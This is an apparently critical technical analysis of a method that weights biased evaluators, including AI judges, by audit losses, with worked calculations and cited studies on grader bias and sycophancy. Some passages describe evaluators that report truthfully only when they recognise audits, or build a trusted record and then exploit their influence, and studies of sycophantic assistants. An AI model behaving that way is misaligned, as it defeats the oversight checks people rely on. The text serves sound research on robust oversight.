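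### Distance from an audit signal

In their earlier paper on objective decoupling, from February 2026, Ghasemi and Crowley measure loss against an audit signal instead. They call it an axiom, and their examples are safety constraints, physical constants and logical facts. The method, Epistemic Source Alignment, works as follows:

1. The learning system takes an action, and every evaluator scores it.
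2. With a fixed probability, one in ten in the main experiments, the system also obtains the audit signal for that action.
3. If it does, each evaluator's loss is the absolute difference between their score and the signal. The system updates the weights with the exponential rule and rescales them to add up to one.
4. Whether or not there was an audit, the system learns from the weighted average of the scores.

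The audit signal affects only the weights. Ghasemi and Crowley assume that the signal is much cruder than the true reward, so the system couldn't learn the whole task from it. For example, the system can't learn how to reach the goal from a rule against stepping into lava, but it can use the rule to detect an evaluator who approves of doing so.

For this to work, biased evaluators must do worse on the audits than truthful ones. The loss gap makes this precise:

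loss gap = lowest expected loss of any biased evaluator − highest expected loss of any truthful evaluator

Ghasemi and Crowley call a positive gap "informational dominance". This assumption concerns both the audits and the evaluators, and it can fail, for example if truthful evaluators are much noisier than biased ones.

The rest of the derivation is short. Divide the total weight of the biased evaluators by the total weight of the truthful ones. Rescaling doesn't affect this ratio, and with equal starting weights it begins at the number of biased evaluators divided by the number of truthful ones. Suppose that every evaluator's loss on each audit equals its expected value. An audit then multiplies each biased weight by at most exp(−rate × lowest biased loss) and each truthful weight by at least exp(−rate × highest truthful loss). The ratio therefore shrinks by a factor of at least exp(−rate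 × gap) per audit:

ratio after t audits ≤ (number biased / number truthful) × exp(−rate × gap × t)

With eight biased evaluators and two truthful ones, the ratio starts at 4. At a rate of 0.5 and a gap of 1, it is at most 4 × exp(−6), or 0.0099, after 12 audits. If the system audits one step in ten, that takes about 120 steps. The table shows how many audits bring the ratio below 1% at a rate of 0.5.

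| Biased and truthful evaluators | Gap of 1 | Gap of 0.5 | Gap of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 2 | 12 | 24 | 120 |
| 98 and 2 | 17 | 34 | 170 |
| 998 and 2 | 22 | 44 | 217 |

The size of the biased majority hardly matters, because the number of audits needed grows only with its logarithm. This is a major advantage over weighting evaluators by their distance from the panel. Adding 990 biased evaluators requires ten more audits when the gap is 1, but no number of audits is enough when the gap is zero.

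### Expected losses and actual losses

The derivation treats actual losses as if they always equalled their expected values. Ghasemi and Crowley use an "approximately equal" sign at this step of their proof, but not in the final bound. A truthful evaluator will sometimes do worse on an audit than a biased one, and early bad luck can outweigh a small difference in their expected losses.

Suppose that a biased evaluator's loss exceeds a truthful one's by 1 on average, and that the difference has a standard deviation of 3 and is independent across audits. After 12 audits, the total difference averages 12 and has a standard deviation of 3 × √12, or about 10.4. If the total is roughly normally distributed, there is a 12% chance that the biased evaluator still has more weight than the truthful one. If the average difference is 0.1 and the standard deviation is still 3, the formula gives 120 audits,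 after which the chance is 36%.

To reduce this chance to about 2%, the expected total difference must be two standard deviations above zero. That takes 36 audits for a gap of 1 and 3,600 for a gap of 0.1, so a gap ten times smaller requires a hundred times as many audits.

Mourtada and Gaïffas (2018), in *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime*, found the same dependence when they analysed Hedge with random losses. The best evaluator has a reliable lead only after an initial phase, dominated by luck, that lasts on the order of ln(N)/gap² checks. Their gap is the difference in expected loss between the best evaluator and the next best.

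If the gap is positive and the audits are independent, the biased evaluators' share of the weight still eventually shrinks exponentially, because the average losses approach their expected values by the law of large numbers. But the formula can greatly underestimate how long this takes, especially when the gap is small.

### Weight gathers on one evaluator

The aggregate approaches the report of the evaluator with the lowest expected loss, although Ghasemi and Crowley also conclude that it converges to the truth. The update that reduces the weight of biased evaluators also shifts weight among the truthful ones, toward the one with the lowest expected loss. If two truthful evaluators have expected losses of 1.0 and 1.2, a rate of 0.5 multiplies the second one's relative weight by about 0.9 per audit. After 100 audits, the second has about 0.005% of the first one's weight.

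The panel then no longer averages out noise. With 100 truthful evaluators and a noise variance of 4, the variance of the aggregate rises from 0.04 to almost 4 as the weight moves to one of them. A learning system that faces the same choice repeatedly can still average out the noise, but more slowly than if it used the whole panel.

Equally good evaluators don't keep equal weights. Suppose the difference between two evaluators' losses on each audit has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. After 400 audits, their total losses typically differ by about 20 through luck. At a rate of 0.5, there is an 83% chance that one of them has more than 90% of the pair's combined weight.

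One remedy is to lower the rate as checks accumulate. Mourtada and Gaïffas study a version in which the rate is proportional to one over the square root of the number of checks so far. Differences in total loss that are due to luck grow with the square root of the number of checks, so the falling rate cancels their growth, and equally good evaluators keep comparable weights. Any lasting difference in expected loss still eventually moves the weight to one evaluator. An aggregator could instead use the audits only to exclude evaluators who have done badly, and average the rest equally.

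Another option is the gradient trick, which makes the aggregate compete with the best fixed mixture of evaluators instead of the best single one. For squared loss, it replaces each evaluator's loss with

2 × (aggregate − right answer) × evaluator's report

Suppose the aggregate is 7 and the right answer is 6. An evaluator who reported 4 gets a loss of 8, and one who reported 6 gets a loss of 12. The less accurate evaluator gains weight relative to the accurate one because the aggregate was too high, and giving more weight to the lower report brings it down. *A Second-order Bound with Excess Losses* (2014) explains that any guarantee for these substitute losses carries over to the comparison with the best fixed mixture. Two truthful evaluators with independent noise can therefore both keep their weight. However, the guaranteed bound is looser, and Pfitzner and colleagues warn that using substitute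 losses won't necessarily improve results in practice.

### Simulations with 80% biased evaluators

Ghasemi and Crowley tested their method in three simulated settings, with 80% of the evaluators biased in the main tests. They compared it with the plain average, the median, the Dawid–Skene method (which infers reliability from agreement) and a system that imitates the majority, though not every comparison appears in every setting.

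The first setting is a ten-by-ten grid with a goal worth 20 points, four squares of lava worth −50 each and a square of candy with no real value. The biased evaluators give the candy 10 points and the lava only −1. The audit signal is −50 whenever the system steps into lava. Systems that learned from the plain average or the median went for the candy. The audited system learned to ignore the biased evaluators and behaved safely.

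The large loss gap made this an easy test. One audited step into lava gives each biased evaluator a loss of 49, which multiplies its weight by about 0.00000000002 at the rate of 0.5 that Ghasemi and Crowley selected. The lava audits also solved the candy problem, but only because the same evaluators were wrong about both. Since the system audits one step in ten, it has to enter lava ten times on average before one of those steps is audited. That is harmless in a simulation, but a real system would need a way to audit dangerous actions without taking them.

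The second setting is Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns its true reward mainly by moving forward. Eight of ten evaluators penalise movement, so a system trained on the plain average learns to stand still. The audited system learns to hop roughly as well as one trained on the true reward.

It is unclear what the audit signal was in this test. Ghasemi and Crowley describe it as a "Progress Axiom" that checks whether the robot moves forward when it makes an effort, but their table of settings lists it as "Latent Reward (Ground Truth)", which is what the evaluators are supposed to estimate. If the table is right, the system received the true reward on about 5,000 of its 50,000 steps. The experiment would then show that accurate audits can identify biased evaluators, but not that a crude rule like the Progress Axiom is enough.

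The third setting is a bandit problem, in which the system repeatedly chooses among ten actions to find the best one. It has ten evaluators and 5,000 steps, so it gets about 500 audits. The measure of failure is regret, the total reward lost by not always choosing the best action. When 80% of the evaluators were biased, regret grew linearly for the plain average and for Dawid–Skene, which means they kept making the same mistakes. The audited system's regret levelled off. In a separate comparison, the audited system earned an average reward of about 2.13, while a system that imitated the majority earned 0.94.

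Ghasemi and Crowley then varied the share of biased evaluators in the bandit problem:

| Biased share | Dawid–Skene | Audited weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Finds the best action | Slightly more regret |
| 20% | Finds the best action | Finds the best action |
| 40% | Sometimes chooses worse actions | Finds the best action |
| 60% and 80% | Fails | Finds the best action |
| 100% | Fails | Fails |

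The theory predicts the pattern up to 80%, because Dawid–Skene requires the evaluators to be mostly right, whereas the audited method requires a positive loss gap and at least one truthful evaluator.

The audited system still did better than the other methods when the audit signal was noisy, though its regret rose. Noise in the signal adds to every evaluator's loss and so narrows the gap in loss between biased and unbiased evaluators. For example, if reports have no noise and biased evaluators are off by 1 point, the gap is 1 with a perfect signal, but only about 0.2 if the signal has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 2. Raising the update rate helped up to 0.5, and raising it further to 2 made little difference.

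None of the experiments includes a system that learns from the audits alone. That comparison matters most where the signal is close to the true reward, as it may have been for Hopper. In the bandit problem, 500 audits spread evenly would give 50 per action. If each audit is a reading of the true reward, that could be enough to find the best action without any evaluators. The method is most useful when audits are informative about the evaluators but not about the whole task, and only the grid setting clearly tests that case.

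In another version of the bandit problem, bias spreads from evaluator to evaluator through a network. The audited system moved its weight to those who remained truthful. Multiplicative weights can be slow to do this, because an evaluator who turns biased keeps the benefit of a good record. An evaluator with a 100-point lead over another must lose all of it before the other has more weight. Forecasters have the same problem when a weather model changes. According to Pfitzner and colleagues, the French weather service therefore calculates its weights from only the last 60 days. Ghasemi and Crowley also simulated evaluators who adjust their bias to regain influence, and they analyse this case in a separate theorem.

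### When nobody is truthful

Ghasemi and Crowley write that when all evaluators are biased, every evaluator's weight goes to zero and the system falls back on a safe default instead of following the biased majority. Their algorithm can't do this, because it rescales the weights to add up to one after every audit. With ten evaluators, at least one always has a weight of 0.1 or more.

If all ten have the same bias and similar noise, the audits give no reason to prefer any of them, and the aggregate has the same bias as the plain average however the weight is divided. If their biases differ, the weight moves to the evaluator with the lowest expected loss, who may still be badly wrong. Ghasemi and Crowley report that the system did no better than the "naive baseline" in this case. They describe that baseline as a random policy, but in the other experiments it is a system that learns from the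 plain average, and such a system would follow the shared bias.

A real fallback has to use the size of the losses, which rescaling discards. If even the best evaluator's average loss on the audits is far above what noise could explain, the aggregator can stop using the panel and ask for help. Choosing that threshold requires knowing roughly how noisy truthful evaluators are, which the relative weights don't show.

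## When biased evaluators do not incur the larger loss

Audits shift weight towards truthful evaluators only if biased evaluators incur larger losses in them. Ghasemi and Crowley assume this. If the assumption fails, the same update shifts weight towards the biased evaluators, and further audits make the aggregate worse.

### What an audit loss contains

A report is the true value plus bias plus noise, and the audit signal is the true value plus some noise of its own. Subtracting the signal from the report removes the true value:

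report − audit signal = bias + evaluator's noise − audit noise

Now square both sides and take the expectation. If the two noises are independent and each averages zero, the cross terms vanish:

expected squared loss = average squared bias on the audited items + evaluator's noise variance + audit noise variance

Audit noise adds the same amount to everyone's loss, so it drops out of the comparison between evaluators. A biased evaluator therefore loses more than a truthful one only if

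squared bias + biased evaluator's noise variance > truthful evaluator's noise variance

Ghasemi and Crowley use absolute loss, which doesn't separate into parts as neatly as squared loss. In the earlier example of noiseless reports and a bias of 1 point, an audit signal with a standard deviation of 2 narrowed the absolute loss gap from 1 to about 0.2. With squared loss, the gap stays at 1. Squaring helps less than these gaps suggest, because audit noise also makes squared losses vary more. The expected total difference in loss reaches two standard deviations after 64 audits with squared loss and about 87 with absolute loss.

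### A noisy truthful evaluator against a steady biased one

Suppose the audits are exact. A truthful evaluator's noise has a standard deviation of 3, and a biased evaluator scores 2 points too high on average, with a standard deviation of 1.

| | Squared bias | Noise variance | Expected squared loss | Expected absolute loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 0 | 9 | 9 | 2.39 |
| Biased | 4 | 1 | 5 | 2.02 |

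The biased evaluator does better on both measures (the last column assumes normally distributed noise). At Ghasemi and Crowley's rate of 0.5, the biased evaluator's weight relative to the truthful one's grows by about 21% per audit on average. After 100 audits, there is a 97% chance that the biased evaluator has more weight.

The audits are correct that the biased evaluator is more accurate alone, and anyone who could use only one report should choose that evaluator's, which is usually closer to the truth. But averaging reports across a panel reduces noise without reducing shared bias. The average of ten truthful evaluators of this kind has an expected squared error of 0.9, compared with 4.1 for ten evaluators who share the bias. Audit loss measures an evaluator's individual accuracy, which can be a poor guide to what the evaluator adds to an aggregate.

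Human graders and AI judges can differ in roughly this way. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with people on 570 computer-vision exams, each worth 35 points. Two people marked each exam independently, and their totals differed by 2.61 points on average. Totals from a preview version of Gemini 3 Flash differed from the average of the two people's totals by 1.64 points. Habibullah and colleagues point out that this comparison favours the model, because averaging two marks cancels part of the people's noise, but the model also beat a human grader in a paired test designed to be fairer.

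If all the errors are independent and normally distributed, these figures imply a standard deviation of about 2.3 points for a person's errors and 1.2 for the model's. A model with that little noise could overrate every exam by roughly a further 1.9 points and still lose less than a truthful person. The allowable extra bias would be much smaller with more consistent graders. The average difference within the ten pairs of people ranged from 0.85 to 3.55 points, and the model would lose more than graders like the closest pair even without the extra bias.

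*AlpacaFarm* (2023) is an older example that uses preferences instead of scores. Its best GPT-4 prompt agreed with the majority of three people 68% of the time, and another person agreed with that majority 66% of the time. But a steady GPT-4 annotator differed from its own usual answer only about 10% of the time, while individual people differed from other people's majority 35% of the time. By this standard, the model was about as accurate as one person, but a much larger share of its error was bias.

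Two evaluators with similar losses can therefore need different treatment. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) estimated how much of the change in AI forecasters' Brier scores came from bias, information and noise. One training reward improved the scores in large part by reducing noise. Two others reduced bias and added information but also made the forecasts noisier, which offset some of the gain.

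### Separating bias from noise

For AI judges, the easiest remedy is to repeat the report instead of the audit. The judge scores the same item several times, and the aggregator compares the average score with a single audit signal. With nine independent repeats, the truthful evaluator's expected squared loss falls from 9 to 1, while the biased evaluator's falls only from 5 to 4.1. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) points out that averaging over repeated trials doesn't remove an AI judge's systematic preference for whichever answer comes first. People are harder to test this way because they may remember their earlier scores.

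Another remedy is to average each evaluator's signed errors over several audits, and only then square the result. Errors above and below the truth can then cancel. With exact audits, the expected losses become:

| Audits averaged | Truthful, noise 3 | Biased by 2, noise 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 5 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 4.1 |

The order reverses after two audits, but a reliable comparison takes more. With ten audits, there is still a 5% chance that the truthful evaluator has the larger average error, and with twenty the chance is about 0.5%. Smaller biases require many more audits. If the bias were 0.5 instead of 2, reducing the chance to 5% would take 160 audits.

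Averaging signed errors can also hide bias. An evaluator who overrates long answers by 2 points and underrates short ones by 2 has an average error of zero if both are equally common. Habibullah and colleagues report bias separately for each exam question because a total can hide errors in opposite directions. An aggregator can likewise measure bias separately for long and short answers, but this takes ten audits of each kind instead of ten in all.

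If nobody knows which items the bias depends on, the aggregator can estimate each evaluator's noise variance from repeated reports and subtract it from the squared loss. In the example, this leaves 9 − 9 = 0 for the truthful evaluator and 5 − 1 = 4 for the biased one, even if the bias is positive on some items and negative on others. However, squared errors vary so much from audit to audit that, even with the noise variances known exactly, it takes about 45 audits before the expected difference of 4 is two standard errors from zero. Averaging signed errors reaches similar certainty with ten audits if the bias always has the same sign.

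An aggregator that knows an evaluator's average bias can also subtract it and keep the evaluator. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler, in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, calculated what this costs when each evaluator's bias is the same on every item and all are equally noisy. If r evaluators score each item and each has also scored k control items with known answers,

expected squared error = (noise variance / r) × (1 + 1/k)

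Without control items, whose answers are already known, the biases are not identifiable. For ten evaluators with a noise variance of 9, one control item each gives an error of 1.8, and nine each give 1.0. Knowing the biases exactly would give 0.9. Because control items take time away from items with unknown answers, Liu and colleagues calculated the best split. An evaluator who can score 100 items should spend about 9 of them on control items, or about 15 if the aggregator must also estimate each evaluator's noise level.

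*Are All Experts Equally Good?* (2018), a study of financial analysts' earnings forecasts, supports correcting bias where possible. Accounting for differences between analysts other than bias would have improved accuracy by only a few percentage points. Bias made the differences much larger, and it is easier to observe and correct than other sources of error. But whether correcting for bias works better than weighting by noise depends on the panel. In one of Liu and colleagues' datasets, all the evaluators guessed prices too low, and correcting for bias worked better. In the other, football forecasters had no systematic bias, and weighting by noise worked better.

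### Items that the audits never reach

The loss formula includes squared bias only on the audited items, so bias on other items does not increase the loss. In Ghasemi and Crowley's gridworld, the audits cover lava but not candy. Eight of the ten evaluators rate candy at 10, although its true value is −0.1. The audits detect these eight only because they are also wrong about lava.

Suppose that the same eight evaluators had told the truth about the lava. Without noise, all ten would lose nothing on every lava audit, so the loss gap would be zero and the weights would stay equal. The aggregate value of the candy would then be

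0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−0.1) = 7.98

The system would learn to value the candy at almost 8 points, no matter how often it audited the lava. Three visits to the candy would then look better than reaching the goal, which is worth 20. If the evaluators were equally noisy, the weight would eventually concentrate on one of them by chance, and four times out of five that one would be biased.

A single audit of the candy would almost solve the problem. Each biased evaluator would lose 10.1 points. At a rate of 0.5, this would reduce the biased evaluators' share of the weight from 80% to 2.5% and the candy's aggregate value from 7.98 to 0.15. If each audit had a 1% chance of checking the candy, the system would need about 300 audits for a 95% chance of checking it at least once. But audits based on a safety rule about lava would never check the candy.

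Audits of similar items may not help either. Habibullah and colleagues ran 17 open-weight models on the computer-vision exam and on a machine-learning exam from another course. The models' average errors on the two exams were practically uncorrelated (−0.07), so weighting the models by their errors on one exam would have gained nothing on the other. The model that did worst on the first exam tied for best on the second.

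The way people choose test questions can make coverage worse. *SemStyle* (2018), a study of computer-written image captions, used test questions that the researchers considered clear examples, and revised or removed those that workers consistently got wrong. This is sensible if the questions are faulty, but if the workers share a bias, it removes the questions that would reveal it.

Random sampling solves the coverage problem when someone can supply an answer for any item. When audits can check only certain kinds of items, an aggregator can keep separate weights for each kind. For items that no audit covers, it can ask for help instead of using weights based on other kinds. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* similarly includes a version in which a judge's error rates can differ between groups of items, so each group needs enough audits of its own.

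### Audits that share the evaluators' bias

So far the audit signal has been right on average. If it has a bias c of its own and an evaluator has a bias b on the same item, the loss depends on the difference between them:

expected squared loss = (b − c)² + evaluator's noise variance + audit noise variance

A truthful evaluator now loses c² because of the audit's bias, c. If everyone is equally noisy, the loss of an evaluator with bias b minus that of a truthful evaluator is (b − c)² − c² = b² − 2bc. When b and c have the same sign, biased evaluators lose less than truthful ones if the audit's bias is more than half as large as theirs.

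For example, suppose that most evaluators overrate confident prose by 2 points and the experts who supply the audits overrate it by 1.5. Ignoring noise, a biased evaluator has a squared loss of 0.25 and a truthful one 2.25. More audits from the same experts will only make the aggregator more certain that the biased evaluators are better. If the experts overrated confident prose by only 0.5 points, the biased evaluator would lose 2.25 and the truthful one 0.25, and the aggregator would shift weight toward the truthful evaluators. An audit signal can therefore be somewhat biased and still be useful.

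The term −2bc also appears in Meir and colleagues' formula for an evaluator's distance from the rest of the panel, with the panel's average bias in place of the audit's. An audit signal with the same bias as the panel is no better than the panel's average for identifying truthful evaluators.

In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) test an AI model by replacing one person's label on each item with the model's and checking whether agreement within the panel falls by more than a set margin. In some of their simulations, the people belonged to two groups with different views of the correct answers. A model that labelled like the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group dominated, even if the model was less noisy than the people. A model that labelled like the larger group could pass even if it was somewhat noisier. Omar and colleagues want this result because their test is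 meant to check whether a model preserves the judgement people share, but the same test would favour the larger group's bias if it were used to audit truthfulness.

An audit that looks independent can also rest on consensus. *SemStyle* enlarged its set of test questions by adding ones on which all three annotators had agreed, as the crowdsourcing platform recommended. If the annotators agreed because they shared a bias, later workers would be marked wrong for correct answers. A calculation or a physical measurement is a safer reference because it is less likely to go wrong for the same reasons as the evaluators.

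### Evaluators who behave differently when checked

Even an exact audit of the right items can miss a bias if evaluators know when they are being audited. If an evaluator with a bias of 2 recognises 90% of audits and reports truthfully on those, its average squared bias on audited items falls from 4 to 0.4. A truthful evaluator whose noise variance is more than 0.4 higher will then lose more, although the biased evaluator's reports on unaudited items still have a bias of 2.

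People may adapt to a checker without meaning to deceive anyone. In *Measuring the Reliability of Observational Data* (1973), observers recorded disruptive behaviour while two assessors, each using a different version of the coding rules, checked their accuracy. When the observers knew that one assessor was checking them, they agreed more with that assessor than with the other. When they didn't know about the check, they agreed much less with both and recorded less disruptive behaviour than either. The observers had apparently adjusted their criteria to match those of the assessor they knew was checking.

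Crowdsourcing platforms therefore try to hide their test questions. *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods* (2018) describes placing them at random among ordinary questions, so that workers can't tell which ones affect their pay. This works less well when there are few test questions. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) notes that repeated test questions cause problems when workers flag them. The platform in the *SemStyle* study never showed a worker the same test question twice, so the number of test questions limited how much each worker could do. To get more of them, the researchers turned to questions on which annotators agreed. The need to keep test questions hidden can thus push researchers to use worse ones.

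Deciding which items to audit after the evaluators have reported, as Ghasemi and Crowley's algorithm does, is safer, but it can't hide from them what an audit can check. Evaluators who know that the only rule concerns lava can tell the truth about lava and lie about everything else.

### A theorem about evaluators who adapt

Ghasemi and Crowley argue that evaluators who adjust their bias to keep their influence must become nearly truthful. Their theorem says that such an evaluator's bias can be at most twice the audit noise. Here σ is the average absolute error of the audit signal, and an evaluator's "bias" δ is the average absolute distance between report and truth. The proof has three steps:

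1. A truthful evaluator's report equals the true value, so this evaluator's expected loss is σ.
2. The distance between a biased report and the audit signal is at least the report's distance from the truth minus the signal's distance from the truth. The biased evaluator's expected loss is therefore at least δ − σ.
3. To keep up with truthful evaluators, the biased one must lose no more than σ. So δ − σ ≤ σ, which gives δ ≤ 2σ.

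The first step assumes that truthful evaluators have no noise, although Ghasemi and Crowley's model of a report includes noise. Without that assumption, the bound fails. When the audits are exact, for example, σ is zero, so the theorem implies that no biased evaluator can keep any influence. But the steady evaluator with a bias of 2 loses 2.02 per audit while the truthful one loses 2.39, so the biased evaluator gains influence over the truthful one.

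The other steps still work, and they give a corrected bound:

δ ≤ truthful evaluator's expected loss + σ

If audits are exact and a truthful evaluator incurs a loss of 2.39, a perfectly steady evaluator can have a bias of up to 2.39 and keep its influence. The noisier the truthful evaluators are, the more biased an evaluator can be without losing influence.

When truthful evaluators are noiseless, the original bound is often too generous. If the audit noise is normally distributed and an evaluator can't predict it, any constant bias, however small, increases the expected loss. An evaluator can reach the limit of 2σ by predicting each of the audit's errors and departing from the truth by twice that error in the same direction. The report is then as far from the audit signal as the truth is.

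A small bias within the bound can reverse a close choice, although Ghasemi and Crowley also say that evaluators who stay within the bound are no longer effectively adversarial. Suppose σ is 1, so the original bound allows a bias of 2, and two actions have true values of 5 and 4.5. Eight of ten evaluators underrate the better action by 0.5 and overrate the worse one by 0.5, while the other two rate both accurately. With equal weights, the better action averages 4.6 and the worse one 4.9, so the system picks the worse action.

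Audits would correct this only slowly. If every evaluator's noise is normally distributed with an average absolute size of 1, a truthful evaluator loses 1.414 per audit and a biased one 1.470. At a rate of 0.5, this gap of 0.056 takes about 210 audits to bring the ratio of biased to truthful weight below 1%, compared with 12 audits for a gap of 1. Because luck affects individual audits, it takes roughly 2,300 audits to reduce the chance that one biased evaluator is still ahead of one truthful evaluator to about 2%.

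In Ghasemi and Crowley's simulation, the adaptive evaluators reduced their bias almost to zero. But they chose their bias to maximise their weight, and reporting truthfully is a good way to do that. An evaluator who wants the system to choose a particular action would value weight only as a means to that end. It could report truthfully until it had a large lead in weight, then use its influence on the choices it cared about. The theorem doesn't cover this strategy because it compares expected losses on a single audit.

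### Measuring the loss gap on a real panel

The definition of the loss gap requires knowing which evaluators are truthful, which is what the audits are supposed to reveal. A pilot study can get around this by using different audits for the two tasks:

1. Pick items at random from those the panel will judge, and obtain audit signals only after everyone has reported.
2. On one part of these items, average each evaluator's signed errors, separately for each kind of item that might matter. Treat evaluators as truthful if all of these averages are close to zero.
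3. On the remaining items, calculate every evaluator's loss with the same rule that will set the weights.
4. For each pair of a biased and a truthful evaluator, subtract the truthful one's loss from the biased one's on every item. Calculate the mean and standard deviation of these differences.

The smallest of the mean differences estimates the loss gap. It tends to be too low because it compares the luckiest biased evaluator with the unluckiest truthful one, but underestimating the gap is safer than overestimating it.

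For one pair, the number of audits needed to show that the gap is positive is about

6.2 × (standard deviation of the differences / gap)²

This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap and a 5% chance of finding one when none exists. Detecting a gap half as large requires four times as many audits.

*Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) provides realistic numbers. On 20 handwritten exams worth 20 marks each, the AI grader gave on average 0.68 marks more than a human grader. About 95% of the human marks should fall between 2.01 below and 0.66 above the AI's (the limits of agreement), which implies that the differences have a standard deviation of about 0.7. The researchers had corrected some of both graders' marks after a review, so uncorrected marks could vary more.

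Suppose that the human's marks serve as the audit signal, and that a second grader has the same spread of 0.7 but no bias. The expected squared losses are then:

- AI grader: 0.68² + 0.7² = 0.95
- unbiased grader: 0.7² = 0.49

The gap is 0.46. If the errors are normally distributed, the difference between the two squared losses has a standard deviation of about 1.37, so the formula gives 6.2 × (1.37 / 0.46)², or about 55 exams. Slightly fewer may be enough, because both graders' losses include the same audit noise. But fewer than ten exams would usually be enough to detect the AI grader's average bias of 0.68 marks, so a study can be large enough to reveal a clear bias and still be far too small to show that the bias causes a larger loss.

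A whole panel needs more audits than a single pair, because every biased evaluator must lose more than every truthful one. Eight biased and two truthful evaluators form 16 pairs. If each pair has the gap and spread in this example, auditing about 130 exams gives at least an 80% chance that the biased evaluator loses more in all 16. Omar and colleagues found that about 100 items were often enough for a different test, which checks whether a model can replace a human annotator.

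Small pilots also make it risky to select evaluators by their estimated quality. In simulations with 31 workers and only ten control questions, *Cheaper and Better* (2015) found that a rule penalising uncertain estimates did better than using the whole budget on the top-scoring workers. The rule selected fewer than ten workers.

The exam calculation depends heavily on the unbiased grader's noise. If that grader's marks differed from the audit signal with a standard deviation of 1 instead of 0.7, the expected squared loss would be 1.0, more than the AI grader's 0.95, so no number of audits would make loss-based weights favour the unbiased grader. Subtracting the AI grader's average error from its marks would still reduce its expected squared loss to about 0.49.

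## How human raters depart from the assumptions

On the language tasks described earlier, human raters' errors were much less correlated than those of AI judges. But people share biases too, and several affect how they rate AI answers.

### Preferring answers that agree

AI developers often ask people which of two answers is better and train models on the choices. If people prefer to hear that they are right, their choices will favour models that flatter them. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured this preference in three large sets of human choices. An AI grader scored how far each answer endorsed the user's claims. The grader matched human labels on about 92% of test examples.

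| Dataset | Preferred answer agrees more | Equally | Less | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid crowdworkers) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena (users of a public site) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

These differences are small, and some of the preference is justified, because a good answer agrees with a user who is right. For correct factual claims, the difference was about 14 points in the first two datasets. The clearest sign of bias would be a preference for agreement when the user is wrong, but the datasets conflict on this. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, the difference was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, +3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment.

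Preferred answers may also be better in other ways, especially in Chatbot Arena, where two different models usually wrote them. Experiments that assign the assistant at random avoid this problem. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one model, GPT-5.4-mini, four sets of instructions. One version put accuracy first, one had no special instructions, and two were sycophantic to different degrees. When a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer on a test of common misconceptions, the accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time, the version without special instructions 59.6%, and the most sycophantic 8.7%.

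About 400 people then used one of the four versions, either to discuss policy questions or to get feedback on their emails. They rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. Their ratings of the ordinary version and the sycophantic ones did not differ significantly, although the accuracy of those versions under pressure differed greatly. However, participants rated respect, trust and satisfaction, and the policy questions had no correct answers. The experiment shows that satisfaction is a poor substitute for accuracy, but it does not show that people would misjudge accuracy if asked to check it.

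Many people prefer a sycophantic assistant. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice.

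This breaks the assumption that biases average out to zero. If most raters lean towards the flattering answer on an item, a larger panel will choose it more reliably, and methods that infer reliability from agreement will give the least weight to the raters who resist. Trusted answers can expose the bias if they include items on which the user is wrong. The near-zero difference in Community Alignment also suggests that the choice of raters and instructions matters, though the three datasets differ in too many ways to tell which change would help most.

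### Accepting a summary that is mostly right

Raters can also share a bias because they answer an easier question than the one on the form. A summary usually counts as faithful only if the source document supports every sentence in it. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) suspected that people accept a summary when most of its sentences are right.

The benchmarks in the study have one label per summary, so five AI judges labeled every sentence. The study combined each judge's sentence labels by taking either the minimum, which is 0 if any sentence is unfaithful, or the mean. For a summary with one false sentence out of three, the minimum is 0 and the mean is 0.67. On two of the four benchmarks, the mean correlated better with the existing labels for all five judges. On the other two, it did for three of the five. With the largest judge, the correlations on the HaluEval benchmark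 were 0.47 for the mean and 0.39 for the minimum.

This could happen even if people applied the strict rule, because one mistaken sentence label can change the minimum a lot but barely moves the mean. Zhang and colleagues therefore checked a sample of sentences by hand, and found that the judges' error rates were low enough to rule out this explanation under their model. They also looked at summaries labelled faithful in which all five judges had flagged the same sentence. A human reviewer confirmed that 61 of 78 such sentences were unfaithful. On one benchmark, 40% of the summaries labelled faithful contained at least one sentence that all five judges flagged, compared with 2% on another.

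More raters would not help, because they would make the same substitution. Asking about each sentence separately does help, but the order of the calculation matters. If raters label each sentence correctly 90% of the time and err independently, a single rater will pass all eight sentences of a perfectly faithful summary only 43% of the time (0.9⁸). If five raters vote on each sentence and the strict rule is then applied to the eight majority labels, the summary passes 93% of the time.

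Labels like these are also a poor standard for auditing automatic checkers. Developers often rank checkers by how well they match the human labels, and Zhang and colleagues point out that a checker can score well by overlooking isolated errors, as people do.

### Checking an answer that is already on the screen

People who check an AI system's work usually see its answer first. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied how this affects them. In the first of two experiments, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. They answered each question, asked a chatbot about it, and then answered again. The researchers chose the questions so that the chatbot's first answer was right on exactly three of each person's four.

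People answered correctly 55% of the time on their own and 71% of the time after talking to the chatbot. Always accepting the chatbot's answer would have given 75%. The odds they gave the chatbot's answer typically rose by a factor of about 4.5 when it was right and by a factor of 2.2 when it was wrong.

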